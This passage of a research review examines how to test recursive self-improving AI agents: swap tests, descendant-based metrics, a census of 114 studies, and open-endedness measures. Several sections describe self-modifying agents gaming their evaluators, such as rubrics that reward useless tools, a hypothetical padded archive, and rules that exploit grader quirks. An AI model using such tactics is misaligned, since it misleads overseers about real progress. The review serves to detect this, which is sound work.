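*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, had agents work on two problems in the same run, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward. In the held-out test, agents had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which rewards jumping. The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the comparison needs them.

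| | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Evolving improver | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The evolving improver did significantly better than the fixed one on both problems, but its advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. Much of the gap on paper decisions comes from the formatting failure described earlier, which the fixed improver usually didn't correct in 100 rounds. This kind of problem affects the robot result less, although many of the starting agent's reward functions didn't run.

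This comparison shows whether letting the improver change is beneficial. If the changes had no effect, the two kinds of run would produce the same results on average, so a reliable difference means that the changes mattered at some point. It doesn't establish that the final improver is better than the first. An early change might have led the run to a system that was easy to improve, after which the original improver could have done just as well. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the original and final improvers the same system to improve.

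### The transfer test in *Hyperagents*

*Hyperagents* comes closer to a swap test when it moves improvers to a new domain, where the agents must grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. Zhang and colleagues froze each improver and let it produce up to 50 new task-solving agents. They chose the agent that did best on validation tasks and measured its gain over the starting agent on separate test tasks, which they call improvement@50.

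The original experiment transferred a whole evolved agent, including its improver and its task-solving part. The median gain was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial agent. Chen and colleagues rejected this comparison because either part could have produced the difference. The November 2026 version, which came after their census, separates the two parts. The researchers went through the evolved agent's edits file by file and removed those that changed one part or the other. They then ran each of the four combinations of initial and evolved parts five times.

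| Part transferred | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

Comparing the "neither" and "improver only" rows shows the effect of swapping the improver. Both conditions start with the initial task-solving agent and allow 50 rounds, differing only in the improver. All five runs with an evolved improver beat all five with the initial one by a wide margin. The evolved improvers came from runs on paper decisions and robot rewards, so they had not learned to grade mathematics beforehand. This is strong evidence that they had become better at improving this particular starting agent.

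The choice of starting agent limits what we can conclude. The agent scored zero because its answers were again in the wrong format. A grader chooses one of four grades, so random choices in the right format would score about 0.25, and the underlying model may score well above that as soon as the format is correct. A large part of the 0.62 could therefore come from diagnosing and fixing one fault that affected every answer. This is a real skill that the initial improver mostly lacked, but it may not help much once an agent works properly.

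Starting from an agent that already works is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues used an evolved improver on a published grader, ProofAutoGrader, and raised its score from 0.670 to 0.700 after 200 rounds, a gain of three tasks out of 100. They report no matching run with the initial improver, so this result doesn't show which improver is better at refining a good agent. The experiment also matches improvers by number of rounds, but one with a memory and performance tracker may use more computing per round.

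They then tested whether earlier improvements would continue to help by transferring whole evolved agents to the grading problem and letting the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds. The best agents scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 when the run began with the initial agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial agent had evidently caught up once its improver could change and had more time. The evolved improvers may have saved time early on, but the final scores are weak evidence that their advantage compounds.

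### Judging an agent by its descendants

A swap test measures an improver after a run, but during the run the system must also select which agent will produce the next one. An agent that solves tasks well may still be poor at producing better agents. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine favors high scorers as parents, it can spend money on parents that produce weak successors.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead try to estimate how good an agent's descendants will become. They borrow the term "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. Clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

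CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over agent a and all its descendants at the end of the search

Suppose agent X scores 40% on the tasks and its best descendant eventually reaches 45%, while agent Y scores 35% but has a descendant that reaches 55%. If these outcomes are typical, Y has the higher metaproductivity despite its lower score, because its best descendant does better. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that such mismatches are common, and that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants do.

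Nobody can observe the true value during a run, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The system therefore estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

If an agent has solved 12 of 40 tasks, its child 18 of 40 and its grandchild 12 of 20, the agent's estimated metaproductivity is 42/100, or 0.42. Pooling the results makes the estimate less sensitive to a lucky score than taking the highest score would. Under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine without its proofs.

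Zhang and colleagues used a related measure, the growth score, to choose which evolved agents to transfer. An agent's growth score is the average amount by which its descendants' scores exceed its own, with each difference multiplied by 0.6 for every generation that separates them. For example, if an agent scores 0.30, its two children score 0.40 and 0.35, and its one grandchild scores 0.55, its growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.06. The discount favours agents that lead to improvement quickly, since a gain many generations later may have little to do with the original ancestor.

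Both measures are sensible ways to guide a search, but neither isolates the improver, because descendants inherit their ancestor's task-solving code as well as its way of making edits. In the example of systems A and B, an agent built on B would have more successful descendants even if the improvers were identical. Clade metaproductivity also depends on how the search chooses parents and how much of its budget remains. Researchers still need a swap test to learn whether a promising ancestor is a better improver.

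### What 114 studies report

Chen and colleagues counted how often researchers run these tests. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records, 106 of them dated 1 September or later. A study was eligible if it ran a loop that proposed and kept changes, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Studies whose loops failed were still eligible. Of the 114 eligible studies, 90 call their own system recursively self-improving.

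| Claim | Studies counted | Evidence reported | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | All 90 | A test on tasks unused for selection | 54 (60%) |
| Gains accumulate | 45 that claim it | Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 27 (60%) |
| Gains repeat | All 90 | Audits of two or more full runs | 20 (22%) |
| The improver is better | 26 that claim it | A budget-matched swap test | 4 (15%) |

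The four studies with swap tests are STOP, MetaRSI, *Sivia* and MASS. AIDE² isn't among them because its researchers don't claim a better improver. Three more of the 26 studies start both improvers from the same system but don't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compare evolving and fixed improvers over a run, nine make some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three make none. The proposed system won in 22 of the 23 studies that made a comparison. Most of these researchers ran an experiment to test their claim, but it usually measured something else.

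The census did not count tests of compounding. Two of the studies without clearly matched budgets have part of the design such a test needs, because they test several generations of improvers from the same starting point. For example, RSIFlow gives the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial agent. With equal budgets and enough runs, this design could show whether the improvers' advantage grows from one generation to the next.

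The figures depend on how accurately Chen and colleagues classified the papers. A language-model assistant read each paper in full and proposed codes with supporting passages. A person who hadn't seen these codes then classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which code came from which source, and sided with the person in 174 of them. Overall, the assistant's codes matched the final ones 81% of the time.

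That error rate matters because no person individually checked most of the other codes. The headline figure of 60% for tests on unused tasks is probably too high. Among the 22 studies in the human-checked sample that call their own system recursively self-improving, 45% ran such tests and only 14% audited repeated runs. The sample is small, but here too, audits of repeated runs are much rarer than independent tests of the final agent.

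The count of swap tests is more reliable. A separate coder, who hadn't seen the earlier codes, examined all 43 papers that claimed a better improver or appeared to contain a relevant comparison. These included some established works from outside the search. The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less often on whether a paper had made an adequately matched comparison (72%, with a kappa of 0.50), and half of the 16 disagreements concerned only whether the paper stated that the budgets were equal. A few different coding decisions could change the figure of 4 out of 26, but they probably wouldn't make swap tests the norm.

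The search missed work that uses other names for self-improvement, including *Hyperagents*. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the same rules to 20 established works from another survey. Eight claimed a better improver, and seven of these included some kind of budget-matched comparison, but only STOP included a swap test. The newer *Hyperagents* experiment would probably count as a second swap test.

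Cost partly explains why so few studies repeat their runs. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench costs $22,000, so three full runs for each of two improvers would cost $132,000. But a swap test can be shorter than the original search. Researchers who already pay for a second full run with a fixed improver could spend that money on several shorter runs from one saved agent.

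## Which open-endedness measures hold up when agents control the evaluator

A swap test can show that an improver has become better, but it may still spend every round refining the same few tools. To find out whether an agent keeps producing new kinds of ability, researchers need measures of open-endedness, most of which come from artificial life. These measures rely on the assumption that organisms can't change what selection rewards, but a self-modifying agent sometimes can.

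### Survival under an evaluator

In the artificial world Geb, a gene that lasts longer than expected by chance has probably helped its bearers survive and mate. A tool in a self-modifying agent persists because an evaluator scored the version containing it highly, so its persistence is evidence of usefulness only if the evaluator rewards usefulness.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts can survive selection even as accuracy falls. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, answered an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and altered copies of profitable agents' prompts took their place. When the market fined agents for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it instead charged them for every token they produced, accuracy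 fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of the ten runs under the token charge, the whole final population descended from a single founding prompt, so by survival alone these prompts were the most successful in the experiment, even though they were the worst at arithmetic.

The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and couldn't edit them, so survival was a misleading measure even without manipulation. Gong and colleagues call the effect of a fixed but biased evaluator "selection distortion" and distinguish it from "evaluator drift", in which the criteria change. An agent that writes its own rubrics can cause both.

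A fair evaluator may also be too noisy for survival to be good evidence of improvement. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested common ways of choosing between candidate skills (written instructions for an agent) on command-line tasks. Running each skill once identified the better of two 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. About 62% of the skills that replaced the baseline were worse than it, though the margin of error exceeds 40 percentage points.

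Software also persists by default. In a living population, a useless gene tends to mutate or disappear by chance, but a useless file stays in a codebase until someone deletes it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working version in its archive, so an activity counter applied to the archive would measure only each version's age.

### The nearest published studies

No published study appears to have computed the activity statistics or the MODES metrics on language-model agents. The closest study is *TerraLingua*, which measured novelty, depth of descent and complexity, but its agents don't rewrite their own harness.

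Pilgrim and colleagues ran something very like a shadow. In their neutral condition, the system removed two random agents per round and gave their replacements altered copies of randomly chosen survivors' prompts. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is what we would expect if the model that rewrites the prompts tends to improve them. Subtracting a shadow run isolates what selection added but discards any gain from good proposals, and the quality of a self-modifying agent's proposals is part of what researchers want to measure.

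In the neutral condition, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants after 25 rounds, so a 25-round persistence filter would have passed about a third of the founding lineages by chance.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. In each chain, a language model altered a small program 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid change. They recorded both the exact program and its structure, which keeps the control flow but replaces specific terms such as "left" or "is wall" with general placeholders. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a structure that had already appeared, which leaves at most about 20 new structures in 300 steps. Most of the variation came from swapping terms within the same structure, so counting program texts would show much more novelty than counting structures.

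The programs were written in a tiny language for controlling an agent on a grid, which limits their possible structures. But conventional random mutation in the same language didn't converge in a comparable way, so the model probably caused the convergence. A shadow run for a language-model agent should therefore use the same model to propose changes, because random edits would produce a different baseline.

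Researchers have also computed ANNECS, the count of new challenges that agents later solve, on tasks written by language models. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) counts a new task only if a model also finds it interesting compared with those already solved. The count rose "for as long as we could afford to run it", which the paper treats as evidence of continuing progress. But a model's judgment of what is interesting also guides the search, so a judge with different preferences would provide better evidence.

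### A padded archive

The following example is hypothetical. Its results follow from the published formulas, but nobody has run such an agent.

An agent starts with 1,000 lines of code and passes 50% of the tasks in a sealed test. In each of 50 rounds, it adds a 40-line tool and a 10-line rubric that awards one point for having that tool. It deletes nothing, and no addition changes the result of any sealed task.

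A researcher counts the added tools and rubrics as components. The band for new activity runs from 10 to 12 rounds, and the persistence filter lasts 10 rounds. A model outside the loop rates the novelty of each new tool from 0 to 5. Suppose it rates them all 4 because they do unrelated things.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 25 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 13 | 25.5 |
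| New activity | 0 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Novel components so far, after the filter | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Lines of code | 1,050 | 2,250 | 3,500 |
| Observer's rating of the new tool | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent's score on its own rubrics | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| Sealed pass rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At round 50, two parts have each counter value from 1 to 50, so new activity is 2 × (10 + 11 + 12) / 100 = 0.66. It declines after round 12 because the formula divides by diversity, which keeps growing. The agent could avoid this decline by adding one part each round for every ten it already has. Diversity would then grow without limit, while mean activity would approach 11 and new activity about 1.15. Before any comparison with a shadow, these trends belong to class 4a, where Bedau and colleagues placed life on Earth.

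A shadow run would expose this particular agent. If the shadow accepts each proposed part by coin toss and also deletes nothing, its parts are about as old on average as the real ones, and subtracting its mean activity leaves roughly zero. But if each round also deletes the two parts with the fewest rubric points, and the agent writes rubrics that favour 20 useless tools, those tools will outlast anything in a shadow with random deletions. The difference from the shadow is then evidence of selection, but by criteria the agent chose.

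Real skill libraries also grow without much benefit, even when the agent isn't manipulating the measure. In *Selm* (2026), a library grew from five skills to ten while accuracy on the tasks used for selection stayed at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added only two skills and marked down four. In one setting in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an unmanaged library ended with 312 skills, compared with 31 when the system could delete them. Averaged over all the settings tested, an unmanaged library improved performance by only 2.1% over no library.

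Code and text size are no better as indicators, because they can change independently of performance. *SkillZip* (2026) found that skills grew to about 5.2 times their original length over five rounds as repeated rules, overlapping procedures and narrow exceptions accumulated. Pelleriti and colleagues found that programs for contest problems typically ended at about their starting length, though some did better on the private tests.

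### Removing parts and checking the sealed score

MODES measures complexity by counting the parts whose removal lowers fitness. For the padded archive, that count depends entirely on which score is used as fitness.

| Added parts whose removal lowers the score | Round 1 | Round 25 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score on its own rubrics | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Sealed pass rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any tool or its rubric lowers the agent's own score by one point, so every addition counts as useful by that score. The sealed pass rate stays at 50% whichever one is removed, so by that measure the same archive shows no growth in complexity.

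In an audit of evolved agents, Zeng and colleagues took the rule that seemed most responsible for each agent's gain and added only that rule to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically exploited a grader that accepted only one answer format, or a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one. When the researchers repaired the evaluations and rescored the same evolved agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Removing the rule and rescoring with the original grader would probably have made it look like one of the agent's most valuable parts.

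Some growth does pass this kind of test. *Skill-V* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and changed only its skill library. The model succeeded on 78.59% of tasks without a library, 88.99% with the initial library and 95.30% with the evolved one. This is good evidence that the evolved library contained something useful. It doesn't show how many of the new skills mattered, because the system had also revised old skills and the test replaced the whole library at once.

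Counting how often an agent uses a part is easier than testing the agent without it, but less reliable. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, points out that retrieving a skill doesn't establish that the agent follows it or benefits from it. In one case, the system repeatedly accepted edits to its skills, yet the task succeeded in only 2 of 35 iterations.

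The main practical problem with removal tests is noise. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that repeated scores of the same agent had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. With that much noise, their formula requires about 80 evaluations of each version to detect a 2-point drop reliably. Testing 100 parts would take more than 8,000 evaluations, including those of the complete agent.

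Noise could also bring back the apparent growth that the sealed score removed. If each test has a 5% chance of marking a useless part as useful, the padded archive will appear to have about one useful part among 20 at round 10 and five among 100 at round 50. The threshold for counting a part as useful therefore has to become stricter as the number of parts rises. Removing all the additions together is a quicker first step. If the score stays the same, the additions have no net benefit, though a useful tool and a harmful one may have cancelled each other out.

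An agent can also inflate the results of a removal test that uses the sealed score. If its harness won't start when any file is missing, removing any one of the 100 parts lowers the pass rate from 50% to zero, so all of them appear essential. This could happen by accident if a prompt requires the agent to call a certain tool first.

*EvoTER* (2026) gives a milder example of dependence that is hard to interpret. Its robot agent succeeded in 92% of trials with all its tools, 50% without its perception tools and 40% without its planning tools. The agent could make new plans, but it couldn't update the skills it had learned with all its tools available. Some of the loss may therefore have come from skill instructions that no longer matched the available tools, and an agent that could revise them might have lost less.

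Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing a part with a harmless substitute instead of deleting it. They can also add the part to the starting agent, as Zeng and colleagues did with single rules. Above all, they should report the number of useful parts alongside the sealed gain over the starting agent, because an agent with 100 indispensable parts and no gain has only become more fragile.

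### Four questions for each measure

Four questions help to identify which measures an agent could distort.

If a researcher measures diversity by counting files, an agent that decides how to divide its code can inflate the result. It can split one tool into ten files, so that the tool is counted ten times, without adding any functionality.

Dates of creation and deletion are unreliable if the agent can edit the log. Storing a copy where the agent can't edit it is an easy fix.

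**What reference stays fixed?** A sealed test stays fixed, while a rubric that the agent rewrites does not.

**How easily can the agent inflate the score?** The score on any explicit formula becomes easier to raise once a search can target it. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) uses one complexity formula both to guide evolution and to analyse the results. The optimised systems scored higher on it than random ones, as expected. The better evidence is that they also scored higher on frustration, a separate physical property that the search hadn't targeted.

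The verdicts in the table are inferences from the formulas and experiments above. No study has tested them together on a self-modifying agent. The verdicts assume that the agent can edit its own evaluator but not the sealed test.

| Measure | Who defines the units | Who keeps the record | What stays fixed | Cheapest way to inflate it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and activity | Researcher, but the agent divides the code | Outside log needed | Nothing | Add unused files | Describes change only |
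| Activity minus a shadow run | Same | Outside log needed | Random selection | Write rubrics that protect chosen parts | Detects selection, not usefulness |
| Novelty after a persistence filter | Same | Outside log needed | Length of the filter | Leave unused files in place | Describes change only |
| Code size | Researcher | Saved code | Nothing | Repeat text | Not evidence of improvement |
| Removal test on the agent's score | Researcher and agent | Saved versions | Nothing | Reward each new part | Fails |
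| ANNECS | Whoever writes the tasks | Outside log needed | Limits for difficulty and success | Generate slight variations | Holds only if the agent controls neither tasks nor success checks |
| Model observer outside the loop | Observer | Outside log needed | Observer and its instructions | Add varied but useless parts | Useful for finding candidates |
| Removal test on the sealed score, with the sealed gain | Researcher | Saved versions | Sealed tasks | Pass more sealed tasks | Holds for abilities the test covers |

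Better instructions can make a model observer stricter. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tells its judge to score exact duplicates and tiny adjustments as zero, and to ignore changes to comments or logging. These rules would catch an agent that kept renaming one tool, but not the padded archive, where each tool differs from the others.

Hughes and colleagues propose a more theoretical definition, which requires novelty and learnability. Whether a system meets it depends on what the observer tries to predict, so an archive of varied but useless tools might pass if the observer cares only about their design. Zhu and Van Roy's similarly theoretical definition requires an agent to keep acquiring information that leads to increasingly valuable performance. If the sealed pass rate defines the reward, the padded agent never acquires such information, so this definition correctly excludes it, but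 the definition isn't yet a practical test.

### Abilities the sealed test misses

Suppose the padded agent adds a tool for reading scanned engineering drawings in round 30. The sealed test contains only programming tasks, so removing the tool does not change the pass rate, and the repaired measure excludes a real new ability along with the padding.

*EvoTER* shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Without its vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, the agent still succeeded in 80% of trials at sorting bottles but failed every trial at stirring vegetables. Without its planning tools, it failed every trial at sorting bottles and succeeded in 20% at stirring. A sealed test with only one of these tasks would give a misleading picture of which tools matter.

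A fixed test also limits how much novelty the measure can detect, just as a fixed anchor limits an evaluator. Adding new tasks raises the limit, but someone has to know what those tasks should cover.

A model observer could help with that choice by reading the saved code and nominating parts that seem to provide a new ability. People who hadn't seen the code would then write tasks for each claimed ability, which makes the tasks less likely to suit one tool's peculiarities. Researchers would test the agent on these tasks with and without the nominated part. The starting agent should attempt the same tasks, in case it could already do them.

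The observer's preferences would still influence which abilities get tested, and an observer like the one in *TerraLingua* might overlook dull but useful tools. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by also testing a random sample of what the observer rejected. For example, if it nominates 10 of the 50 tools, they could test those 10 and another 10 drawn at random from the remaining 40. Finding two useful tools in the random sample would suggest that the observer missed about eight in all, though the estimate would be very uncertain with such a small sample.
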